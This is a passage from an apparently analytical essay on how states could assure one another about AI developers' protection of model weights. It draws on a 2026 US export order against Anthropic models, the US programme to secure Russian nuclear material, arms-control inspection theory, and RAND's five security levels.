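| July 1 | The public, worldwide | American organisations first, with international partners to follow |

The list made more sense as a first step than as a final ranking. Anthropic described the organisations as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and the department could presumably check American ones faster than foreign ones. But some foreign defenders were already familiar to Washington. Australia's signals agency had been exchanging intercepts with the NSA for decades and had joined Glasswing three weeks earlier.

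### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's third letter records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. The letter does not define a breach or give the company a right to a hearing.

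According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company will give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses in the safeguards and share its threat reports with them before publication. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers on a shared standard for security and evaluation. Anthropic had already trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

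These commitments could produce much of the evidence an allied government would want about a developer, but Anthropic made them only to the United States. Britain's institute can learn only what the company chooses to show it. American evaluators have the company's promise, and a US department can shut the model down if the company breaks it. The commitments also mainly concern misuse by customers rather than theft of the weights.

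### From July to December

Foreign governments regained access slowly. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not have access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had released that version to approved partners on September 1.

Britain's position also weakened. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute for testing before release, although similar American organisations received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a protectionist trend among American developers. But at about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. These reports do not show that the American government told Anthropic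 to exclude the British. If Anthropic made that choice itself, Britain's access depended on the developer as well as on the American government.

No second order against a named model seems to have become public by early December, though there could have been one, since the department sends such letters privately. The White House's executive order of June 2 remains the more formal policy. It asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that the American government sees a model before any other "trusted partner" does. Officials use a classified threshold to decide which models are covered, so an ally may not know which ones the Americans have examined.

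For chips, the department has returned to naming countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally rescinds the diffusion rule. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. Singapore had joined Pax Silica as a founding member less than a year earlier. The bureau warns that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion.

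The November rule also restricts data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It does not govern who may use an American model, so governments cannot learn from it whether they will have access to the next Mythos.

### Disregard for allies or haste?

One reading of the June order is that allied tiers do not carry over to AI. Britain receives American intercepts "without request" under the UKUSA agreement, yet it could not get permission to use a commercial product that had been on public sale three days earlier. The best evidence for this reading is the list of June 26. Officials had had two weeks to think and had heard allied leaders complain in person, but they still admitted only American organisations.

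The other reading is that officials acted in a hurry, without a policy towards allies in mind. They gave the company 90 minutes and barred its own foreign engineers. Ten days earlier the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release beforehand. If officials had planned a policy towards allies, they would probably have decided what to do about Britain before the prime minister's office called. The American-only list lasted four days before the department dropped the licence requirement for everyone.

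Haste explains the first order better, though it doesn't fully explain the list or the reported refusal to Britain. Even a rushed decision can show what officials do by default. Lutnick's order was much like the NOFORN marking a hurried analyst puts on a document, except that it applied to a running model. No standing agreement like UKUSA covered Claude, so Britain had to ask for an exception after the model was already off.

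The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the United States would rank its allies. Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners and the diffusion rule suggest that most of the same friendly countries would be near the top. The episode is stronger evidence that an alliance alone does not entitle a government to use an American model. Britain's institute had tested both models before their release, but that gave Britain no right to keep using them.

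## American help in securing Russian nuclear material, and why rivals are seldom included

Britain could at least ask for an exception to the order of June 2026. Rivals seldom have that option, because they are usually left out of arrangements for sharing secrets or for checking how well another state keeps them. A few arrangements do include rivals, such as the NSA's "exceptional" level of cooperation and NATO's limited sharing with Russia. The most ambitious was a programme in which the United States spent more than a billion dollars over two decades on protecting Russia's nuclear material.

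The programme also resembles security assurance for AI developers, because Russia held dangerous material, the United States feared its theft, and Russian officials let Americans see some of the defences.

### A common fear of thieves

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia inherited about 600 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. A terrorist group could make a bomb from as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium. Soviet security had relied on watching workers closely and punishing offenders severely. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report from the office that audits the American government for Congress, describes how this system broke down as organised crime grew and nuclear workers' wages arrived late. The sites had little modern equipment for detecting theft, and one or two people could carry the material away in portable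 containers. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, adds that nuclear staff had lost their benefits and job security just as they gained the freedom to travel.

Congress authorised help for the former Soviet states in 1991. The Energy Department, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began working with Russia on its nuclear material in 1993. Much of the early contact was between scientists. The directors of the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had visited their Russian counterparts in 1992, and from 1994 American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian institutes. The department kept this method when it set up a permanent programme in 1995, paying for the work through its laboratories, whose experts designed the improvements with staff at each Russian site.

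The teams began with simple measures that took six to twelve months, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). They bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, sealed containers, and required two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material. Over the next 18 to 24 months they added motion detectors, cameras, central alarm stations and computerised inventories. The inventories mattered as much as the locks, because staff couldn't tell whether plutonium was missing unless they knew how much the site held.

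At Mayak, a major plutonium producer, the Americans paid for one-ton interlocking concrete blocks to cover trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Each container had a bar code and a seal that would show if anyone had tried to open it.

The United States limited the help it gave. The new security systems fell short of American standards and were designed to stop a dishonest employee or a small gang, because protecting every site against armed terrorists would have cost too much. The guards received helmets, bulletproof vests and radios but no weapons. National Academies' *Protecting Nuclear Weapons Material in Russia* (1999) lists this restriction among the programme's principles, along with careful protection of sensitive information. In January 2003, new American guidelines largely ruled out help at sites that supported deployed warheads because, according to GAO's *Weapons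 of Mass Destruction* (2003), officials feared strengthening Russia's armed forces.

### Checking buildings that Americans could not enter

The Energy Department wanted its experts inside the buildings to identify the material, design a suitable system, and confirm that Russian staff had installed it properly and were using it as intended. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy often refused, citing national security and secrecy laws. In February 2001 the American teams had no access to 104 of the 252 buildings that needed better security. These included 93 of the 127 buildings at nuclear weapons laboratories, but none of the 36 at the navy's fuel sites.

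Attempts to work without access went badly. At Sarov, Russia's main weapons design laboratory, the Americans handed over equipment for Russian staff to install in some of the closed buildings, but the department's reviewers still considered the risk of theft high. At Tomsk-7, a team installed security systems without verifying what they protected, and the material turned out to pose little danger if stolen. In September 1999 the department suspended new work at six weapons sites.

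The department then looked for alternatives to entry. Under guidance from January 2000, a Russian site could offer photographs and videotapes of its rooms before and after the work, a visit by a single American, and a written certificate from the site's director. The contract would specify which of these the site had to provide, and the department would pay only after receiving them. The two sides later added remote video monitoring, and by 2007 such methods had allowed work at some buildings that Americans had previously been unable to enter.

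A photograph taken when the work is finished can't show the condition of the equipment years later. GAO's staff visited nine sites for the 2001 report and saw many systems working well, but they also saw an open, unguarded gate at a storage building and guards who ignored a metal detector. The Americans completed their work at one facility in 1998, but Russia kept them out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in severe disrepair, and the department had to spend about $800,000 to fix it.

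| Date of count | Material covered | Buildings covered | Buildings closed to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | 192 of 603 tons | 115 of 252, of which 81 were complete | 104 of the 252 |
| January 2003 | About 228 of 600 tons | 99 of 243 complete | 74 percent of those in the weapons complex |
| September 2006 | About 300 tons | 175 of a planned 210, of which 124 were complete | All those at two warhead assembly sites, which the plan left out |

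The figures for 2006 overstate the progress. They include 15 buildings outside Russia, and GAO complained that the department called a building "secure" when it had received only the simple measures. The total of 210 also covered only buildings where the department planned to work. It left out two sites where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads, although American officials believed these held hundreds of tons of material. In November 2004 the United States had shown senior Russian officials Pantex, the Texas plant that does the same work. Russia did not show the Americans its own sites in return, and it also rejected offers of help that required no American access.

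The programme nevertheless reached most of the places it was meant for. *Nuclear security in Russia* (Bunn and Kovchegin, 2018) puts the final total at about 210 buildings and 97 storage areas for nuclear weapons, which it describes as a large fraction, but not all, of such places in Russia.

### Why the programme ended

Russia needed the money less as its economy recovered. In September 2006 the deputy head of Rosatom, the ministry's successor, said Russia no longer needed American help and found it easier to pay for its own security. The main legal agreement expired in June 2013, but work on nuclear material continued under another.

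The crisis over Ukraine in 2014 ended most of the remaining cooperation. The United States imposed sanctions and suspended cooperation on nuclear energy. That October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Frank Klotz, the head of the American nuclear security agency, said Russia was reviewing how cooperation would continue. In December Russia stopped nearly all joint work on nuclear security. Bunn and Kovchegin attribute the decision partly to the political tension, and partly to Russian unease about foreigners visiting sensitive sites and resentment at being treated as a weak state that needed help.

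Congress also made it harder to resume the work. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes a ban, renewed every year since fiscal year 2015, on most new American spending on nuclear security in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but no secretary had done so by 2020. A few exchanges survived, including technical advice on Russian regulations.

When the programme ended, the United States lost most of its information about the sites. At one of them, several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors were unfinished in 2014. The site planned to finish them, but the American team could not confirm that it did. By 2020 the latest direct assessments of most sites were at least five years old. Bunn and Kovchegin nevertheless judged Russian material much better protected than it had been 25 years earlier. They also mentioned weaknesses that American experts noticed before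 leaving, such as window gratings that an employee could open from inside without setting off an alarm.

An index from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2023), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, shows the same gap. Russia scored 70 out of 100 for security and control measures, but only 28 for its assurances to other countries. Russia may be guarding its material fairly well while giving foreigners little evidence that it does.

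### How much should an inspector see?

Russia refused many of the visits because an American who came to inspect a lock might also learn about the weapons behind the door. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in arms control, where rivals agree to limit their weapons. Such agreements are rare, even though they could save both sides money without weakening either relative to the other. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret.

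In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like. If the inspectors would catch any cheating at once, the two sides don't need to trust each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such inspections because inspectors learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race.

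Their argument puts two conditions on a single quantity. Let t be the chance that the inspecting state detects cheating, which rises as the other state opens more of its sites. The level of t must be high enough that cheating doesn't pay. It must also be low enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what its inspectors have learned. If the lowest level that deters cheating is t₁ and the highest safe level is t₂, an agreement with inspections is possible only when

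t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂

and if t₁ is higher than t₂, no value of t will do.

Suppose that state B promises to stop making a certain missile, and state A wants to inspect B's factory. (The numbers here are invented, and the sums are simpler than those in Coe and Vaynman's model.) B would gain 60 points by cheating undetected but lose 40 if A caught it and withdrew the benefits of the agreement. B's expected gain from cheating is therefore

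60(1 − t) − 40t = 60 − 100t

which falls to zero when t is 0.6. The inspections must be thorough enough to give A at least a 60 percent chance of catching B.

Keeping the agreement is worth 40 points to A. If the factory makes nothing else of military value, A learns little there, and exploiting that knowledge is worth only 50t. A then prefers to keep the agreement as long as 50t is no more than 40, so t can be as high as 0.8. Any level of inspection between 60 and 80 percent satisfies both sides.

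Now suppose that the same factory also makes B's secret air-defence radars. A's inspectors would learn much more, and exploiting what they learn would be worth 100t to A. A keeps the agreement only if t is at most 0.4, but B will cheat unless t is at least 0.6, so no agreement with inspections is possible, although both states would be better off with one.

B could solve the problem by moving the radars to another factory. A might also be able to do without inspectors. If its satellites and spies alone had a 60 percent chance of catching B, the two states could make an agreement that involved no visits to the factory.

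In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether B was cheating, however much B was tempted to cheat and however little A trusted it. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm and inspect each other. By this account, what else inspectors would find at the site matters more than hostility in explaining why rivals fail to reach agreements.

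### Iraq, battleships and mobile missiles

Iraq in the years before the American invasion of 2003 is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. It mostly obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and running Saddam's personal security. The United States was then trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

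Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could count them from spy and newspaper reports. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, because countries with conscription could expand their armies fast and civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It particularly wanted to hide the shortage from France, which might otherwise have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. France was a friendly state, so the fear of revealing weakness can prevent inspections between allies too.

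A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count because they could move at night, out of the satellites' sight. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but later concluded that it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. The treaty that eliminated these missiles relied on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

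Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the problem. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the CIA's conduct in Iraq gives them reason not to. States can also limit inspections to places with few other secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Open societies should find agreements with one another easier because outsiders already know much about them.

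### Doubts about the argument

Other scholars give more weight to what states want from an agreement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or to make war less likely. If so, talks could fail because neither side can get the terms it wants, regardless of what inspectors could see. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. This reply is more convincing when the weaker side would accept its position in return for savings than when it hopes to catch up.

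Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise considers why adversaries would negotiate at all before considering how they could verify an agreement. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman, whose model starts with two states that would both gain from a deal, though some rivals may never be in that position.

Scholars also disagree about Iraq. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman point out that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, settled the question at modest cost. This shows that enough access would have worked, but the group had that access because Saddam's government had fallen, and a government in power would be unlikely to grant it.

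The historical evidence also depends heavily on what officials said they feared, and officials can cite spying to hide less respectable motives. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so they were important, but some of that spending would surely have gone ahead even if inspections had been harmless. Still, the theory explains well why states limited some weapons and not others at the same time, which general hostility can't explain.

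### Other reasons to leave rivals out

The problem of inspections explains why rivals struggle to check each other better than it explains why they seldom exchange secrets. One reason they seldom do is that allies usually share intelligence about a common enemy, whereas each rival's most valuable intelligence is often about the other. Rivals that do exchange secrets tend to fear the same third party. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that even Cold War arms control served partly to contain challenges to joint American and Soviet dominance.

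Another reason rivals are seldom included is that a state can do little after a rival misuses a secret. If a rival breaks a limit on missiles, the other side can build missiles again, but it can't take back a secret. An ally that misuses a secret risks losing the benefits of the alliance, as New Zealand lost exercises, training and easier access to American arms over a dispute that didn't even involve a leak. A rival receives few such benefits, so it has less to lose.

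Punishment can also fail because nobody wants to impose it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This may be overstated, since the United States did cut off and sanction Russia over Ukraine. But if the criticism is even partly right, better inspections alone won't deter cheating, because cheaters who are caught must also face a penalty.

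The third-party rule also gives allies a say. American intelligence about hackers may include reports from Britain or the Netherlands, which the United States couldn't pass to China without their consent. It could remove those reports before sharing the rest, but the allies couldn't easily check that it had removed everything, and some might send less in future. They would have in mind incidents like President Trump's reported disclosure of a partner's secret to Russian officials in 2017. This is a strong reason to keep rivals out of intelligence exchanges, but it matters much less for evidence about a fence or a lock, because no ally supplied that evidence.

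### Why Russia let the Americans in

The programme in Russia avoided several of these difficulties. Both governments feared that terrorists would steal nuclear material. In 2005 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin jointly called nuclear terrorism one of the gravest threats their countries faced, and Russia had terrorist groups on its own territory. Russia also wanted to keep its own plutonium. It therefore had less reason to cheat than a state that has promised not to build a missile, and the Americans could accept weaker evidence. The main danger was that a site would take the money and neglect the work. The Americans reduced this danger by paying only after the site had supplied the agreed proof. They could withhold payment if it didn't, a kind of remedy that states usually lack against a rival.

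Russia also badly needed the money at first. At six of the nine sites that GAO visited for the 2001 report, Russian officials said they would find it hard to run the new systems without help. GAO told Congress in 2003 that Russia had also failed to pay the $275 million it had agreed to contribute to a nuclear storage site at Mayak. But the arrangement depended on Russia remaining poor and willing to be seen as poor. People GAO interviewed for its 2020 report said Russia would expect any new cooperation to be between equals.

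Above all, the Americans could protect most of the material without learning how Russian bombs worked. GAO's 2003 report allows a comparison with Russia's chemical and biological sites, which the United States was also helping to secure. The Americans had good access to the chemical weapons sites, which their officials attributed to Russia having already declared its stockpile and let in international inspectors. But after more than four years, they had improved security at only two of the 49 biological sites where the two countries had joint projects. Russia's health ministry kept them out of five of its sites, reportedly because taking part would have meant admitting that the sites had worked on Soviet biological weapons. Russia opened the sites where it had little left to hide, as Coe and Vaynman's argument would predict.

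The Russian navy fits the argument less well. It had warheads to protect, yet it invited the Americans in and worked closely with them. By early 2003 the Americans had improved security at 33 of the 36 naval warhead sites in their plans, while the atomic energy ministry still kept them out of most of its weapons buildings. Fear of inspectors also can't fully explain why Russia rejected help at the two warhead assembly sites even when no American would have entered. Pride or suspicion of American equipment may have played a part. Both the attitude of the organisation in charge and the secrets it held seem to have mattered.

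AI developers would present a harder case in one important respect, because the rival receiving a report on their defences would also be the most likely thief. The Americans who visited Mayak had no need to steal plutonium, since the United States had plenty, and both governments feared theft by terrorists, criminals and other states. An American AI developer has to worry that the rival's own intelligence service will steal its model weights.

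## Proposals for tiers of security assurance between states with AI developers

Britain is much less likely than China to steal an American developer's model weights, so assurance should be easier to arrange between allies than between rivals. Allied governments already work together on AI, but as of early December 2026, no public arrangement assures one state that another state's developers protect their weights.

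### What the AI institutes and the Five Eyes do

Britain's AI Security Institute has worked most closely with its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two governments signed a memorandum on testing AI models in April 2024. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, measuring skills such as hacking and biology. CAISI's work moved closer to security assurance in 2025, when it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the product was using. OpenAI fixed them. But those flaws were in a customer product, and neither institute appears to have published anything about how well a developer protects the servers that hold its model weights.

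A larger group of institutes has met since November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The membership doesn't match any existing tier, since it includes Kenya but not New Zealand or Germany. In December 2025 the group dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government's press release. As the new name suggests, members discuss how to measure what a model can do, most recently in Seoul in 2026. They don't inspect one another's companies.

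Members also have national interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body, but an ally might wonder how readily CAISI would report bad news about an American company.

Britain has made smaller agreements too. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a May agreement under which the British institute and a new Australian institute aim to share information about emerging capabilities and ways of testing them. In April Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes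 her as saying that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Five Eyes countries discussed AI in two joint statements in the summer of 2026, but neither deals with how developers protect their weights. On June 22 the heads of their cybersecurity agencies warned that frontier AI would change attack and defence within months. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports their advice to organisations in general: connect fewer systems to the internet, repair flaws faster, replace old equipment, control who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. An AI developer could usefully follow all of it, but the agencies didn't report whether any had.

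The interior ministers of the same five countries met in Sydney on August 25 and 26. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". Two months earlier, an American order had cut the other four countries off from two such models. The ministers also discussed which model characteristics might call for more government scrutiny, and compared lessons from AI emergency exercises. The communiqué doesn't describe the scenarios, but a theft of model weights would be a good one to rehearse.

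The nearest thing to security assurance comes from European law. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to protect those models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Developers that follow the accompanying code of practice report to the European Commission on each such model, including its security. The Commission can therefore get evidence from an American company without asking the American government to vouch for the company. That evidence is still mostly the company's own account, and European officials can't easily inspect sites in the United States to check it.

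### Coalitions with an inner and an outer group

Several writers have proposed AI alliances that would imply tiers, but most focused on who would build or use the technology rather than who would check its security.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed two groups of countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The inner group, a tight alliance of democracies, would develop superintelligence together. Britain would bring the researchers at Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip industry, and other allies would add their wider industrial base. The outer group could include countries that aren't democracies. Members of the outer group would share in the peaceful benefits, and the alliance would promise not to use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would not try to build their own and would accept limits on military and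 other dangerous uses.

Aschenbrenner's model for the inner group is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. This history makes the precedent less encouraging than it sounds, because an ally in the innermost tier lost access just as the technology became central to American power, and regained it once it had something to trade.

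Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, also wants democracies to lead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries that support it, until even the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete. A state's tier would thus depend on its type of government and, outside the original coalition, on its political support. The American rules for sharing secrets, by contrast, depend on whether a state can protect what it receives. A democracy whose ministries leak secrets would qualify for Amodei's coalition but should not receive a report on the weak points of Anthropic's servers.

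In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought draw on a commercial model. Intelsat was the international body that set up and owned a worldwide communications satellite system from 1964. Members bought shares and voted in proportion to them, which at first gave the United States a majority. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that this arrangement served both the United States and its allies better than a purely American system would have, and that a joint project to build general AI could borrow from it. Other countries would have less reason to build a competitor if they owned part of the project.

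Shared ownership would change who could demand assurance. A country that owned 5 percent of a model would want to know how well the project guarded it. If Japan had invested and New Zealand had not, Japan would have a better claim to assurance. Intelsat's open membership did not bring in the main rival, the Soviet Union, which stayed out for decades and set up its own system.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang deal more directly with the theft of weights in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare the weights of dangerous models to nuclear material, which the great powers have a common interest in keeping from terrorists. They are less hopeful about keeping the great powers' spies out of one another's projects, and expect rivals to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems about to win outright. On this view, an American promise that terrorists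 can't steal a model would be useful to China, but might worry it if the promise also covered theft by China.

None of these works sets out what members of a coalition would tell one another about security. Aschenbrenner has a chapter on protecting American laboratories from Chinese spies, but it is advice for Americans. A scale of how good a developer's security is would be a useful starting point for seeing what an assurance could contain.

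### What RAND's five levels could certify

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each based on the strongest kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker that the developer could probably stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
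| SL3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest employee | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading intelligence service on an ordinary operation | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the very best services on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

The scale lets a government describe a developer's security to an ally without revealing specific weaknesses. If the government says a developer meets SL3, the ally can infer that criminals would probably fail to steal the weights and that a determined Russian operation might well succeed. The measures for the higher levels include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting what can pass through the machines that hold them. RAND thought in 2024 that developers would need their government's help to reach SL5.

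To be useful to an ally, a certificate would have to show the security level, which models and sites it covers, when they were last checked, and whether the test included employees. Companies' public claims can leave out the attackers an ally fears most. For example, when Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes aimed specifically at the company from the threats covered.

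Checking a developer's security gets harder as the security level rises. Inspectors usually test security by trying to break in. If they succeed, the developer has failed, but if they don't, a better team still might. Only a few organisations could convincingly imitate an SL5 attacker, and most of them are intelligence services. The NSA is one and Britain's GCHQ is probably another, so Britain could offer to test an American developer's servers, with the developer's permission.

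Certificates would also go out of date quickly. In June the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned, as Muncaster reported, that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" because AI makes attacks easier. RAND's figures for money and staff date from 2024. If a gang with a good AI model can now do what once took a hundred experts, a developer that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it, even if it has changed nothing.

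### A four-tier arrangement, as an illustration

The arrangement below is invented. It shows what assurance might look like if the United States followed its existing tiers of trust and offered evidence about an American developer.

| Tier | States in this example | What they would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other four Five Eyes members | Inspection findings, including weaknesses |
| 2 | Other NATO members, Japan and South Korea | Details of security incidents |
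| 3 | Friendly states such as Switzerland and Singapore | A pass or fail result at a stated RAND level |
| 4 | All other states, including rivals | A public statement that inspections take place |

Each tier would also receive everything the lower tiers receive. The findings would be the most dangerous documents, so American officials might show them to a British colleague without giving the colleague copies.

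Suppose inspectors test a California developer against SL4 in March and reach the servers holding the weights through an account belonging to its cooling contractor. The developer closes the account in April. In June its staff discover that someone used the same account in February to copy documents on training methods but did not reach the weights.

Britain would learn how the inspectors got in and what else they tried. France would hear that an intruder had taken documents in February through a supplier's account, that the account was now closed, and that the weights appeared to be safe. Switzerland would hear only that the developer had failed, and perhaps that it had passed a second inspection in the autumn. Brazil and China would know only that the United States inspects its developers every year against a published standard.

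Even giving Switzerland only a one-word result, "pass" or "fail", creates a security risk. Any thief who saw a "fail" in March would know that the developer was worth attacking before it repaired the fault. The United States could report only passes, but the Swiss would soon treat silence as a failure. It could instead delay reporting a failure until the developer had repaired the fault, which is safer but leaves Switzerland without a warning during the weeks when it might have wanted one.

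### Do trust and need fall in the same places?

The main argument for such tiers is that a detailed finding helps whoever steals it. The risk grows with the number of readers. Suppose each state that receives a finding has a 2 percent chance of leaking it within a year, and that the leaks are independent. (The figure is invented.) With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 8 percent for the four other Five Eyes members and about 47 percent for the 31 other members of NATO. Some members are surely leakier than others, which strengthens the case for choosing them individually, as the NSA does. A pass or fail result can go to many more states because a leak would do less harm.

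Allies also already have channels for sharing classified information. An American official could mark a finding REL TO USA, GBR and send it over an existing network to a British official who already has a clearance. This would require no new treaty, although the developer might object if it had given the information to Washington in confidence. Before sharing a finding with Brazil or Kenya, officials might have to agree on clearances, storage and how to handle leaks.

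But few allies could give anything similar in return. The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies. France has its own developer, Mistral, and Google DeepMind is based in London, though an American company owns it. Australia and New Zealand have no frontier developer. Under the UKUSA agreement each side had intercepts to exchange, but nearly all the inspection findings shared among allies would come from the United States.

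Allies could exchange one kind of help for another, as Norway did when it gave the NSA signals from foreign space systems. Britain could offer its institute's testing skills, and the Netherlands its influence over the machines that make advanced chips. It is unclear how much Washington would give in return. Anthropic reportedly declined to give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release, which suggests that at least one American developer thought it could do without British testing. A one-sided arrangement can last, as many intelligence relationships do, but the American government could drop it with little loss.

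A second difficulty is that the states most exposed to a theft may be in the lower tiers. If Chinese spies stole a model that was good at hacking, they would probably use it against Taiwan before Portugal. Yet Taiwan belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, and in the example it would receive at most a pass or fail result. Ukraine is similarly exposed to Russia. The diffusion rule ranked Taiwan higher, apparently because of its chip factories, but put Ukraine in the middle group.

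NATO's rule for urgent warnings to partner troops suggests a partial remedy. An agreement on AI could let officials warn Taiwan that a thief had taken a dangerous model, without revealing how the theft was done. Trust would still determine which states saw inspection findings, but any state in danger could get an urgent warning. This would serve exposed states better than the arrangement in the table, but the warning would come only after a theft. Until then, Taiwan would still have to rely on a certificate whose basis it couldn't examine.

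It also matters who does the inspecting. American inspectors might go easy on an American company, particularly one whose models the armed forces use. France would find British inspectors more convincing, but they would need to enter the company's most sensitive rooms, and both the company and the American government would have to agree.

### What rivals could work on together

China would be in the bottom tier of any arrangement like this one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines what technical work on AI safety could still be shared. It weighs the risks that joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give one side a chance to do harm, for instance by planting flawed code.

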